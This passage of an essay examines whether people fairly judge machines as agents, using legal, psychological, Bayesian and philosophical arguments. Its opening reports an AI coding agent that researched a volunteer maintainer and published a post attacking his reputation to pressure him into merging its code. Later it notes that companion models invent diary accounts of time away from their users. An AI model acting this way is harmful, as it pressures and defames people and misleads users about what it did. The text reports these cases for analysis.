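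In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that volunteers were struggling to review a surge of poor contributions from coding agents. The volunteers had therefore required every new piece of code to involve a human who could show that they understood the changes. People may still use AI to write code, but the policy excludes contributions that nobody understands well enough to answer questions about.

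Willison notes that the task also carried the label "Good first issue", which projects use for work that suits newcomers. According to one reader's comment under Shambaugh's post, the maintainers knew about the inefficiency and left it there so that new contributors could learn by fixing it. If so, even a better solution from a machine would have defeated that purpose, and excluding machines from the task didn't imply that they were unable to do it.

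Shambaugh attributes agency to the agent throughout his account. He writes that it researched his past work, tried to damage his reputation and tried to shame him into accepting its code. He wrote his reply on the project's website mostly for future AI agents that might read it, to help them learn how contributors should behave. He concedes that such agents are computers playing characters, but considers this irrelevant, because it makes no difference to a householder whether a burglar is a career criminal or just trying out burglary. Shambaugh thus enforced the exclusion while treating the agent as capable of pursuing goals and perhaps of following norms.

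It is unclear how much the agent acted by itself. Willison points out that a person could easily prompt an agent to write such a post. The anonymous operator later contacted Shambaugh, who published the operator's statement in a follow-up post, *The Operator Came Forward*. The operator described the project as a "social experiment" to see whether an AI agent could contribute to scientific software. They had told it to find and fix bugs and to blog about its work, and otherwise sent replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported comments on its proposals, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me".

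The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before publication. One sentence in the operator's statement says "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the surrounding denials suggest that "not" is missing. The agent's personality file called it a "scientific programming God" and told it not to back down if it was right. The operator didn't know when that instruction had entered the file, which the agent could edit.

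Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. His evidence for autonomy included 59 hours of continuous activity and long posts that appeared too quickly for a person to have researched and written them. He acknowledged that the operator's story could be invented, and no outsider had the agent's full activity logs.

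If the operator dictated the post, the accusation of prejudice came from a person complaining about how a machine was treated, and the agent's words are no evidence of its own goals. The case for the rule is the same whoever wrote the post. The maintainers needed someone who understood the code and could answer for it, and an operator who told the agent not to ask would not have met that requirement either.

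### Programs as tools in the law of agency

An American legal rule that seems to deny machine agency outright uses "agent" in a special sense. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) contrasts this sense with the one in computer science. A standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig describes a rational agent in terms close to goal-directed choice, as one that selects the action it can expect to score best on some performance measure, given what it has perceived and already knows.

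In law, an agent is someone who represents someone else. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) defines agency as a relationship in which two persons agree that one, the agent, will act on behalf of the other, the principal, and under the principal's control. Someone who sells a house for its owner is an agent in this sense, but a burglar who carefully plans a break-in for himself is not.

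The Restatement summarises judge-made law for courts and lawyers. Its section 1.04 defines a person as an individual, a government body, or an organisation or other entity that can hold rights and incur obligations. Under comment e, an official explanation attached to that section, "a computer program is not capable of acting as a principal or an agent" (quoted in Powell, *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*). The comment classifies programs as instruments of the people who use them, though it limits this to programs available "at present".

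In *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, the law professor Deborah DeMott explains that the rule treats a program as "not capable of acting" because it is not a person that can hold rights and be subject to obligations. Out of context, the phrase sounds like a claim about what programs can do. DeMott compares a program to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. If it malfunctions, even in a way its user did not anticipate, the consequences under agency law are the same as for any other tool. The user cannot compare it to an employee who goes off on a "frolic" of his own and commits a wrong for which the employer is not liable.

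Something can have legal personality without making goal-directed choices, or the reverse. A corporation is a person for this purpose although it has no brain. Animals are not persons, but according to Powell, the notes to section 1.04 quote the philosopher Charles Taylor's view that animals really have purposes and desires, so a cat can be stalking a bird whatever an observer thinks. Maritime law sometimes holds a ship itself liable, but DeMott observes that a ship cannot appoint an agent or control the lawyer who defends it.

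A program could gain a form of legal personality without any change to its abilities. Powell describes a proposal by the law professor Shawn Bayern to give a program control of a limited liability company with no human members. The company would be the legal person, and the program would direct it. A state could prevent this by amending its company law, also without changing the program.

Some of the reasoning behind the rule does deny that machines act for themselves. The notes cite an article by Joseph Sommer, who argues that a programmed machine cannot be an agent because it owes no duties, cannot be sued, has no interests of its own and lacks volition, since it only follows its programming. Duties and lawsuits concern legal status, but volition concerns what the machine can do, and Sommer's argument about volition depends on machines being simple. Powell argues that this argument applies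 to automated systems, which work in structured settings, but not to autonomous ones, which can plan and manage unexpected events. He would therefore recognise autonomous systems as persons under agency law.

Desai and Riedl reject that conclusion, although they accept most of what Powell says about the machines' abilities. They define AI agents as software that can perceive its surroundings, reason, and follow a user's instructions without constant direction. They see no point in managing software with the incentives and penalties that work on people, and would instead limit what it can reach through the interfaces that connect it to other systems. In their view, a program can select actions to pursue a goal and still legally be the tool of the person who runs it.

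## Why the label changes the judgment

American agency law treats every program as a tool, whatever the program can do. A viewer of the hospital floor plan has no such rule to apply, yet the word "robot" may still make her less willing to say that the dot took the lift in order to deliver the samples. She may assume that a robot follows a fixed script, think that the purpose belongs to its programmers, or have learned from others to rate machines lower. Researchers can partly separate these causes by changing what people know about a machine and checking whether their judgments change.

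### Assuming a fixed script

If the viewer hesitates because she pictures a fixed list of routes, she should judge the robot more like a person once she learns that it can plan. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo, 2022) tested this idea for moral judgments. The researchers analysed responses from 625 British participants, who each read about a character called Alice. Alice was human in one version and a machine in the other four. The machine versions differed by a few words, which described Alice as high or low in agency and high or low in experience, the two dimensions from the survey by Gray and colleagues.

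Participants then read nine stories and rated how wrong, how harmful and how intentional Alice's action was in each. In one story she digs through a grave with an excavator because she hasn't noticed it. In another she consistently gives female employees lower pay rises. Zhang and colleagues used the ratings to estimate how wrongness (W) depends on harm (H) and intention (I), each measured from 0 to 1:

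- Human: W = 0.161 + 0.204H + 0.372I + 0.226HI
- High-agency machine: W = 0.198 + 0.215H + 0.222I + 0.310HI
- Low-agency machine: W = 0.198 + 0.380H + 0.222I

The predicted wrongness of an accident that does the greatest possible harm (H = 1, I = 0) is 0.37 for a human, 0.41 for a high-agency machine and 0.58 for a low-agency machine. If the agent fully intends the same harm (H = 1, I = 1), the figures are 0.96, 0.95 and 0.80. Participants therefore judged a low-agency machine more harshly than a human for accidents and less harshly for deliberate harm, while they judged a high-agency machine much as they judged a human. Across all combinations of harm and intention, the average distance from the human formula was 0.030 for high-agency machines and 0.068 for low-agency ones.

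The researchers left the machine's capacity for experience out of these formulas because it had no consistent effect. It may still matter, since one of its effects was significant in one of their two statistical models.

The two models also give different results for intention. The formulas above come from the simpler model. The second accounts for some participants generally giving higher ratings than others. In both models, agency made harm matter less to the judgment of wrongness in most cases. But in the second model, agency also made intention matter *less* unless harm was above about 0.79, and the median harm rating was only 0.4. The evidence that people are more forgiving of a capable machine's accidents is therefore stronger than the evidence that they pay more attention to its intentions.

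All four machine versions used the same label, "machine", so at least part of the usual difference between judgments of humans and machines seems to come from beliefs about what machines can do. This fits the brain-imaging study by Abu-Akel and colleagues, in which players' mentalising areas responded to a strategic opponent whether it was a human or a computer. However, the questions Zhang and colleagues used to check perceived agency covered self-restraint, memory and telling right from wrong, so the descriptions in their study may have changed beliefs about moral competence as well as planning.

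Different words for a machine can also suggest different abilities. Dawtry and Callan (2023), in *Hazardous machinery*, asked people to read about accidents in 24 settings. In one, a metal rod impales the shoulder of a car worker who is repairing a conveyor belt. Some participants read that "an autonomous fabrication robot" was moving the rod, and others that "a fabrication machine" was. On seven-point scales, the 145 participants in the first study gave autonomous robots 0.27 points more agency and 0.29 points more blame than machines. The differences were 0.30 and 0.35 in a second study with 143 people, who thought that neither robots nor machines could feel much.

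These differences are small, and the label was not neutral. "Autonomous" means that the robot controls its own behaviour, so a reader who attributes more agency to it is using information she has just received. Dawtry and Callan suggest that the label works somewhat like a stereotype, since the same device could fit either description. But a device that fits the description "autonomous" is more likely to choose its own movements than one that fits only the other description.

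In the first study, the extra agency people attributed to the robot statistically accounted for about half of the extra blame they gave it. The researchers infer that people blame a robot more because they see it as more of an agent. They did not test the reverse, that people first blame the robot and then attribute to it the abilities that would justify the blame.

Their third study provides better evidence for their account, because both descriptions called the machine a robot and differed only in its abilities. The 282 participants read about an armed military robot. The more sophisticated version had better sensors and navigation and needed less human oversight. Participants rated its agency at 4.24 on average, compared with 3.15 for the simpler one. After reading that the robot had fired in unclear circumstances and that a girl had died, they also blamed the sophisticated version more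 (3.53 against 2.95).

People evidently adjust their judgments when they learn how capable a machine is. It is less clear what they assume when nobody tells them. Neither team asked participants how they thought an ordinary machine worked, so the idea that "machine" makes people think of a fixed script remains a plausible guess.

### Looking past the machine to its makers

A viewer might accept that the detour had a purpose but attribute that purpose to the engineers who wrote the route-planning software. Crowell, Deska and colleagues found possible evidence of this kind of transfer in *Anthropomorphism of Robots* (2019), though they had expected people to see more human qualities in a robot that made its own decisions. They told ninety-nine students either that a robot was fully autonomous or that a person was controlling it from another room. The students then watched a short video of the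 robot demonstrating its abilities and talking to a student about college football, and marked which adjectives on a list described it.

The students applied more social adjectives, both kind and unkind, to the remote-controlled robot (p = .02). Crowell and colleagues suggest that the students were describing the person in the other room. This would also explain why participants in Wiese and colleagues' experiment followed a robot's gaze more closely when they thought a human controlled its eyes. But Crowell and colleagues proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and they didn't ask the students whom they had in mind. On another measure, in which students ranked traits such as "thoughtful" and "devious", what they were told about who controlled the robot made no significant difference.

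The result also concerns sociability, and a robot can pursue a goal without being friendly. Autonomy raised ratings of agency in Dawtry and Callan's studies but lowered ratings of social qualities in this one. Both effects could occur with the same robot if people think it can act alone but is unfriendly.

Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, tested more directly how thinking about a machine's programmers affects people's judgments. In August 2025 they gave 1,002 American adults a story about a runaway mine train carrying four miners, who will die unless someone diverts it onto a side rail, where it will kill another miner. Participants judged whether diverting the train was permissible and whether it was the right thing to do. Depending on the version, they judged a repairman, a repair robot, the same robot with a note that the company's engineers had programmed it, or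 the engineers' decision to program it that way.

| Whose choice participants judged | Permissible | Should divert the train |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot, engineers mentioned | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers | 62.9% | 65.3% |

When the story mentioned the engineers, fewer people thought the robot's action permissible (p = .029), and the approval rate was close to that for the engineers themselves. Participants may therefore have been judging the engineers when asked about the robot. But when the story left the engineers out, participants judged the robot much as they judged the repairman. Most adults presumably know that people program robots, but at least in this story, the word "robot" doesn't seem to have been enough to make participants think of the programmers. If it had been, mentioning the engineers should have changed little.

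Chen and Xie offer two other explanations. Participants may object to turning a tragic exception into a rule for every future case, or to giving a machine such a decision at all. Some of the written reasons support the second explanation. Among people who judged the robot, 7.6% mainly objected that robots lack moral agency or should not make life-or-death decisions, and this rose to 12.4% when the story mentioned the engineers. The increase is only about a dozen people, and a language model sorted the answers, so this is only weak evidence that thinking about programmers makes a machine seem less of a moral agent.

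Dawtry and Callan found no sign that people share out a fixed amount of responsibility, so that giving more to a machine leaves less for the humans. Participants blamed the safety manager almost equally whether an accident involved an autonomous robot or a machine. They also blamed the commanding officer about as much when a military robot was sophisticated as when it was simple (5.02 and 5.03). They blamed the operator slightly less for the sophisticated robot, but the difference was not significant. People can apparently see more agency in a machine without blaming the people behind it less. These were all accidents, however, and people may divide credit for a success differently.

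### Learning to rate machines lower

A viewer could also have picked up a low opinion of machines from the people around her, without having a definite belief about how this robot works. This would help explain why, as Kawai and colleagues noted, Japanese people tend to see more agency in artificial agents. Language models offer an indirect way to study the idea because they learn from human writing, so a bias in their judgments may have come from people.

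*The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026) compared how 556 people and 13 language models judged literary style. The study used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that tells the same trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 ways. GPT-4 wrote a version for 30 of these styles. Judges saw Queneau's text (in English translation) beside GPT-4's and chose the one that better matched the style. The texts had no author labels, correct labels or swapped labels.

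| Share choosing GPT-4's text | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| Language models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels raised the share choosing GPT-4's text by 13.7 percentage points among people and 34.3 among the models. All 13 models favoured work with a human label. The labels people saw named Queneau, so they may have partly been favouring a famous author over a computer program. The models showed a similar bias when the researchers replaced the names with "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", but the researchers did not test people with these labels.

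The models' written reasons also changed with the labels. For the Cockney version of the story, the models chose GPT-4's text in 9 of 39 runs when the labels were correct and in 35 of 39 when they were swapped. One model praised the phonetic spelling in the human translation when the labels were correct, but another called the same translation "nearly incomprehensible" when it had an AI label.

The label swayed people less easily when they could check the answer. One exercise bans the letter *e*, but GPT-4's attempt used it nine times. When that attempt was labeled as human, 6 of 33 people chose it, compared with 12 of 31 when it was labeled correctly. The models chose it more often with the human label, in 23 of 36 runs compared with 11 of 38 with the correct label.

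Haverals and Martin suggest that the models absorbed a human cultural bias during training. If they are right, exposure to human writing and preferences is enough to produce a bias against machine work, even in a system with no job to lose. Perceived threat, which correlates with substratism in people, would then not be necessary for the bias.

People may not acquire the bias the way the models do. They might rate machine work lower because they feel threatened or because they think machines follow scripts, and then write about machines accordingly. The models would learn the same pattern from that writing whatever the cause. The models might also have learned something accurate, since text that people identify as machine-made has often been poor.

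Models can also match people's verdicts without matching the judgments behind them. *Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared people's views of driverless cars with those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using model responses collected in 2023. In one story, a driver, either human or automated, swerves to avoid a car changing lanes, loses control and kills a pedestrian. On a ten-point scale, Chinese participants gave the human driver an average blame rating of 5.24 and the automated one 6.73. GPT-4's averages were 3.80 and 6.72.

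But the question about the automated car asked how much to blame "the automated driving system and its manufacturer" together, so the extra blame could be meant for the company rather than the machine. In four other crash stories, the researchers asked the models about the car alone. GPT-4 rated the car less responsible than a human driver in two of the stories, and its actions less intentional overall. In earlier research by Hidalgo and colleagues, Americans who read the same stories rated the car more responsible than a human driver and its actions more intentional.

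Chu and colleagues doubt that GPT-4 was just copying people, partly because it blamed the machine more even in their newly written supermarket story. But Hidalgo and colleagues had already used a story about a supermarket delivery driver who swerves to avoid a falling tree and hits a pedestrian. Even a new story would rule out only a memorised answer, because a model that had learned a general habit of blaming machines would apply it to new cases too.

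The models' stated reasons were often that driverless cars run on programmed algorithms and have no intentions. A learned habit may therefore include the assumption that a machine follows a fixed script, which makes the habit and the assumption hard to separate as causes. To study the habit in people, researchers would need to compare groups that have different customs but the same beliefs about what a particular machine can do.

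### Seeing purpose in shapes, computers and companions

People also readily attribute purposes to things that have none. For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel made a short film in which two triangles and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They asked 34 students to write down what happened, and all but one described the shapes as living beings. The students presumably didn't believe that triangles have desires, but they found it natural to describe them that way. The dot on the hospital floor plan is also just a moving shape, so even before reading any label, a viewer may see it as trying to get somewhere.

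Unpredictable behaviour seems to strengthen this tendency. Crowell and colleagues designed their experiment using a theory by Nicholas Epley and colleagues, which holds that people attribute human qualities to other things partly to make sense of behaviour they can't otherwise explain. People who watched a video of two dogs, for example, were more likely to attribute such qualities to the less predictable one. Dawtry and Callan cite a similar result for robots. Viewers may therefore attribute more agency to a robot that does something unexpected than to one that repeats the same route, which confirms their idea that it is following a script.

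People can even attribute the effects of their own movements to another agent. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (Limerick, Coyle and Moore, 2014) describes an experiment in which participants moved a cursor with a joystick. When the cursor's movement deviated from their own by more than 50 degrees, they attributed it to someone or something else.

In *The Media Equation* (1996), the communication researchers Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued that people automatically treat computers and other media as they treat people. In one experiment, participants evaluated a computer that had tutored them. Those who gave their ratings on that computer were more positive than those who used a different one, as if to be polite to it. In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (2023), Heyselaar repeated the original study and found that participants no longer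 treated a desktop computer this way. She suggests that the effect may occur only with new technology. Even the original result showed only politeness, and people can be polite to a machine without believing that it has goals.

Understanding how a machine works does not always stop people from seeing agency in it. *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) reports interviews with ten women who had built or modified their own AI companions, nine of whom described them as romantic partners. The women had connected language models to additions such as external memory, tools and timers that activated the model while they were away. They understood these mechanisms, having set up some of them themselves, and still experienced their companions as making choices of their own. Turing, by contrast, thought that people stop seeing thought in a brain once they can see cause and effect at work in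 it.

Feng and colleagues' interviews show that technical knowledge doesn't always prevent the experience. The researchers recruited people whose public posts already described a lasting relationship with a companion, so the interviews can't be used to estimate how common the experience is.

It is less clear that the women were over-attributing agency. They tended to see autonomy where the software left a decision to the model. For example, a user might set a timer to wake the model, which then decided whether to message her. That decision may well count as agency in the weakest sense. Some companion software also has the model write about what it did while its user was away. If nothing was running between timed wake-ups, a diary entry about an afternoon spent waiting for her describes something that never happened, and a user who believed it would be seeing more in her companion than was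 there.

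## When the substrate is evidence and when relying on it is prejudice

If nine in ten delivery robots follow a fixed list of routes, someone viewing the hospital floor plan who knows this is right to be less confident that a robot chose its detour than that a porter did. A critic who calls this prejudice has to show that she gives the label "robot" more weight than it deserves. The clearest sign is how she responds when she learns more about the agent.

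### How quickly the gap should close

Bayes' rule states how much an observation should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.10 is the same as odds of 1/9. The likelihood ratio of an observation is its probability if the carrier is an agent, divided by its probability if the carrier is not. The rule is then:

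- New odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The numbers here are illustrative. Before watching, the viewer thinks a human carrier has a 0.99 probability of being an agent and a machine has a 0.10 probability. She then sees the dot turn back from the closed fire door and go round by the lift. She thinks an agent would do this 80% of the time and a non-agent 4%, so the likelihood ratio is 20. The machine's odds of being an agent rise from 1/9 to 20/9, a probability of 0.69. On another day the lift is out of service, and the dot finds a way round that too. If this second observation is independent of the first and has the same likelihood ratio, the odds rise to 400/9, a probability of 0.98.

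| Probability of agency | Human | Machine | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before watching | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.89 |
| After one observation | over 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| After two observations | over 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

A fair judge can therefore start with a very large gap and have almost none left after two good observations. A prejudiced judge may keep the gap because she gave the machine a starting probability of exactly zero, which no evidence can raise, since zero multiplied by anything is still zero. Or she may discount each observation, calling the detour a plan when the porter makes it and obstacle avoidance when the robot does, without any reason to think that a robot with no goals would make such detours so often.

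The gap need not shrink with every observation. If a fair judge started with a probability of 0.10 for an unfamiliar insect and 0.01 for a machine, one observation with a likelihood ratio of 20 would raise these to 0.69 and 0.17. The gap would grow from 0.09 to 0.52 before further evidence closed it. People may also revise their beliefs too slowly on any subject. To check for this, a researcher could tell some viewers that the carrier is a porter who has a 90% chance of following a printed list, and ask all viewers whether the carrier is working out the route for itself. If viewers changed their minds quickly about the porter but not about the robot, general slowness would not explain the difference.

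In *The Mimicry Trap*, the neurobiologist Gilestro's main test of bad reasoning about machine intelligence is whether any evidence could change the belief. He asks sceptics to name the evidence that would change their minds. They must describe a test that somebody could run, count a pass equally in favour of a human or an animal, and keep the same standard once the results are in. His historical example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved woman in Boston whose poems printers refused to publish in 1772 because they didn't believe an African woman could have written them. Eighteen prominent Bostonians questioned her and attested that she had. Thomas Jefferson still denied that she was a poet, and Gilestro argues that no better poem could have changed his verdict. Gilestro compares only the form of the reasoning, and says that the wrongs are not comparable.

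By this standard, some of the experiments on labels are reassuring. People attributed more agency to a robot when they read that it was more capable, so they evidently hadn't ruled out its agency beforehand.

### What the substrate adds once the organisation is clear

The viewer used "robot" as a clue to how the carrier works. If she could find that out directly, she might no longer need the clue. Writing F for functional organisation and S for substrate, F screens off S if

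- P(agent | F, S) = P(agent | F)

The left side is the probability that something is an agent, given both its organisation and its material. The right side leaves out the material. If the two are equal, someone who already knows the organisation learns nothing more about whether it is an agent from knowing the material. Suppose a technician shows the viewer, from a record of the carrier's processing, that it holds a map, compares three routes, picks the quickest, and starts again when a door turns out to be shut. If the equation holds, she should not lower her estimate when the technician adds that the processing ran on a silicon chip.

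Without that record, the material still matters to her, but only as a clue:

- P(agent | S) = the sum, over every possible F, of P(agent | F) × P(F | S)

In the simplest case, every carrier is either a route planner, which is an agent, or a list follower, which is not. The machine's starting probability of 0.10 is then an estimate of the share of robots that plan, so it can be checked too. If half the hospital's robots plan their routes, 0.10 is too low, even if the viewer then applies Bayes' rule correctly.

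The equation is a claim about agency and does not follow from probability theory. Someone who thinks only living things can be agents will reject it, but she then needs to argue that the material matters in itself.

Screening off also helps to separate mistaken from justified uses of the label in earlier experiments. The language models that favoured GPT-4's failed attempt to avoid the letter *e* when it was labelled as human were wrong. Even if most machine writing is poor, the words alone show whether a text avoids the letter. Readers who relied on the label to judge whether an adviser had felt similar emotions were using a legitimate clue.

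### The machine that answers from a table

But the viewer usually has no technician to ask. She sees a moving dot, and systems with quite different internal organisations could move it in the same way. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described an extreme hypothetical case, a machine that holds a sensible conversation without any thought of its own.

A person can type only so many sentences in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is enormous but finite. Block imagines a team of programmers who list every such conversation in which one party's replies make sense, and store the list in a machine. When the interrogator types a first sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types that conversation's second sentence. After the interrogator's next remark, it uses all three sentences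 to find a fourth in the same way, and so on. The machine will answer sensibly whatever the interrogator types, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of all its replies, including any clever puns.

He compares this with a man called Jones, who seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once but just copies each one's moves against the other. Jones's moves are excellent evidence of the grandmasters' intelligence, but not of his own. Similarly, if a hospital engineer had stored a response to every combination of doors, the robot's detour would be evidence of the engineer's planning.

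Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it, but he doesn't require the process to be a human one. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to deny that Martians were intelligent if they traded with us and wrote for our journals but turned out to have quite different psychological mechanisms. He also says that a machine with general abilities to learn and solve problems would have intelligence of its own, even though people built it. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, places the fault of the machine in his argument in its linguistic behaviour instead of its inner processes, an objection that doesn't depend on what the machine is made of.

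How much a judge should worry about the table depends on how likely such a machine is. Nobody could build one for open conversation. If an interrogator had only 1,000 possible remarks at each turn, a table covering 30 turns would need 10⁹⁰ branches, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. Large language models cannot be complete tables of their training text either. Gilestro notes that Llama 3.1 70B takes up about 140 gigabytes but was trained on at least 4 terabytes of text. Such models do, however, memorise particular passages and test questions.

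For a delivery robot, the worry is much more practical. A floor with ten doors, each open or shut, has only 1,024 combinations, and an engineer could easily store a route for every one, so a detour around a closed door is weaker evidence than the viewer supposed. She would learn more from watching the robot deal with an obstacle nobody had planned for, such as a ladder lying across the corridor.

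### Trained on what people write

Now suppose the hospital connects the robot to a language model, which sends the ward a message that the robot took the lift because the samples were urgent. If a porter sent this message about himself, it would be good evidence that he had acted for a reason. But the model learned to write by predicting human text, which is full of people giving reasons for what they did, so it might well produce the same message even if urgency had played no part in the choice of route.

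Philosophers have developed this objection mainly for feelings. An article in YFile (2023) argues that LaMDA, a Google chatbot, was trained on a great deal of text showing which descriptions of feelings people believe. Its reports of feelings therefore lose their value as evidence, the article argues, even if the system intends nothing. In IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch says that a researcher who sees signs of feeling in a mouse, unlike one who sees them in a language model, does not have to worry that it has absorbed everything humans find persuasive.

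If, in the example, an agent would send the message 80% of the time, and a system with no goals that had learned from human text would send it 40% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 2. By Bayes' rule, one message raises the probability that the machine is an agent from 0.10 to 0.18, and a second, if independent, raises it to 0.31. The gap with the porter is still about 0.69. Nine independent messages would raise the probability to 0.98, but more would be needed in practice, because messages from one model have a common explanation in its training and are not really independent. So a gap that hardly shrinks can be fair if the evidence is weak. To call it prejudice, a critic must also show that the judge has no good reason for treating the evidence as weak.

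Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, argue that whether we should start by assuming that a being with sophisticated behavior is conscious depends on how it came to exist. If aliens arrived in spacecraft, we should assume that they were conscious, because it would be inexplicable luck if humans were among the few sophisticated species that were. We should not assume the same of a robot that engineers designed to mimic the outward signs of consciousness, because its design already explains those signs. Pober and Schwitzgebel (2024) state that the mimicry argument does not apply to AI built on other principles, and *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness* uses the same Copernican principle to argue that consciousness is possible in substantially different substrates.

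The objection may be weaker for agency than for consciousness. A system could copy every outward sign of pain and feel nothing. But if it copied goal-directed behaviour well enough to keep reaching its goals in unfamiliar situations, it would have to select suitable actions somehow, which is close to agency in the weakest sense. For example, finding a way past the ladder is harder to imitate than a message about urgency.

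A well-chosen test can show whether a creature that learned by watching others is copying them or pursuing the goal. Gilestro describes an experiment by Loukola and colleagues in which bumblebees watched a demonstrator roll a ball to a target for a sugar reward. When the observers took their turn, they rolled the closest ball, whereas mere copying would have led them to the more distant one they had seen the demonstrator move.

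The objections based on the table and the training don depend on a machine being made of silicon. They can apply to people too. Block points out that someone who knew only English could memorise a set of replies in Chinese and produce them without understanding a word. Nor do the objections necessarily apply to every machine. Some language models are also trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for results such as correct answers to mathematical problems. A model that succeeds through such training has been doing more than sounding like a person, though rewards based on human approval could make it more persuasive instead.

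Gilestro imagines a language model turning up on an alien probe, with its behaviour and internal workings unchanged but its training history unknown. He thinks many people would initially consider it more likely to be intelligent than if they knew how it was trained. They wouldn't necessarily be inconsistent, since its training history is real evidence about what kind of system it is. But that evidence should count for less as they learn more about its behaviour and workings. In one study he cites, researchers trained a language model only on sequences of moves from the board game Othello, then found an accurate model of the board inside it.

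### Two biases in testing machines

A judge can also go wrong by treating human performance as the only kind that counts. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes two ways this happens. The paper is about cognitive abilities in general, but its points also apply to agency.

The first, auxiliary oversight, is the assumption that a model that fails a test must lack the ability the test was meant to measure. A model may fail for unrelated reasons, just as a student who knows the answer may fail because of nerves. In one comparison, people did better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen gave the models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better.

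A later version of the paper adds a case in which the model needed more steps to reach the correct answer. The model could repeat an internal processing step as often as researchers allowed. They gave it a sentence about someone who had put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big. The model favoured "jars" as the missing word after a few steps, then switched to the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more. A tester who had stopped early would have concluded that it couldn't solve the problem.

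In Bayesian terms, this bias makes a viewer underestimate the probability that an agent with the ability would still fail. If the robot is stuck in front of a lift because it cannot reach the button, a viewer who decides that it was never trying to deliver anything makes the same mistake. She probably wouldn't draw that conclusion about a porter with both hands full.

The second bias, mechanistic chauvinism, is the assumption that a solution cannot be genuine if it differs from the human one. Millière and Rathkopf compare two machines that add numbers. One has memorised a huge table of sums and cannot answer any sum outside it. The other has learned a general method that differs from ours. Millière and Rathkopf count the second machine as competent because its method works on new cases. They deny competence to the first, for much the same reason that Block denied intelligence to his conversation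 machine.

Millière and Rathkopf also warn against including an ability's physical implementation in its definition. If "planning" means something that neurons do, the definition sets the probability that a silicon system can plan to zero before anyone runs an experiment. They accept that researchers have to begin with human abilities, since these are the clearest examples, but treat them as a guide to what to look for, not a list of requirements. They are equally critical of attributing human qualities to machines without evidence, and don't think that one bias can correct the other.

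### Morgan's canon and the gorilla at Brookfield

Psychologists had the same dispute about animals. In the 1890s C. Lloyd Morgan proposed what became known as Morgan's canon, the rule that we should not explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough. The rule was a reasonable response to admiring stories about clever pets, and the same caution suits a viewer who has seen a robot make a single detour.

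In *Are we in anthropodenial?*, the primatologist Frans de Waal (1997) argued that such caution had itself become a bias. He coined "anthropodenial" for blindness to humanlike characteristics in animals, or to animal-like ones in ourselves. His main example was Binti Jua, a gorilla at Brookfield Zoo near Chicago, who picked up a three-year-old boy after he fell into her enclosure, cradled him and carried him to a door. Some scientists suggested that her maternal instinct was confused, because people had raised her and used a stuffed animal to teach her parenting. De Waal replied that when a man rescues an injured dog, nobody explains away his kindness by pointing out that he grew up around kennels.

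The scientists were right that training can weaken evidence of concern. If keepers had drilled Binti to fetch fallen dolls, her rescue of the boy would be weaker evidence that she cared about him. De Waal objected that they treated training as a reason for doubt only in the gorilla's case. He added that nobody had prepared her for an emergency like this one, which she handled with her own infant on her back. A fair judge would ask in both cases how likely the action was without any concern for the victim.

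De Waal also argued that the appeal to simplicity supports attributing similar mental processes to closely related species that behave alike, because the alternative is to assume a large hidden difference. This argument is much weaker for robots than for gorillas, since robots share no recent ancestor with us. His later view, quoted in *As Smart Emotional Apes We're Not Alone So Let's Get Over It*, was that anthropodenial becomes a greater danger the closer a species is to us, while the opposite mistake becomes more likely for distant species. The case of Binti therefore supports equal standards of evidence for machines, but not the same starting probability.

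Block's table also shows the problem with applying Morgan's canon too strictly. Any finite record of behaviour, including a person's, could in principle come from a stored list, so a judge who must prefer the lower explanation whenever one is possible will never find an agent. The canon makes better sense as advice to start with a low probability of agency, which evidence can then raise. The hypothesis that the robot wants to reach the laboratory predicted that it would try to get past the ladder, whereas a stored list invented to explain each success after the fact predicted nothing.

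### Acting on an uncertain judgment

De Waal ended by asking whether we would rather risk underestimating the mental lives of animals or overestimating them. With machines, both errors can cause harm. Staff who wrongly assume that a robot follows a fixed list of instructions may rely on a single locked door to keep it out of the drug store, without considering that it might look for another way in. If they wrongly assume that it can pursue goals, they may send urgent samples with it on an unfamiliar route, where it stops at the first obstacle and waits. Overestimating a robot may also lead people to blame it for a failure instead of asking who set it up.

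Let U be the cost of treating an agent as a non-agent, and O the cost of treating a non-agent as an agent. If correct decisions cost nothing and p is the probability that the robot is an agent, the expected cost of the first policy is p × U and that of the second is (1 − p) × O. It is therefore better to treat the robot as an agent when

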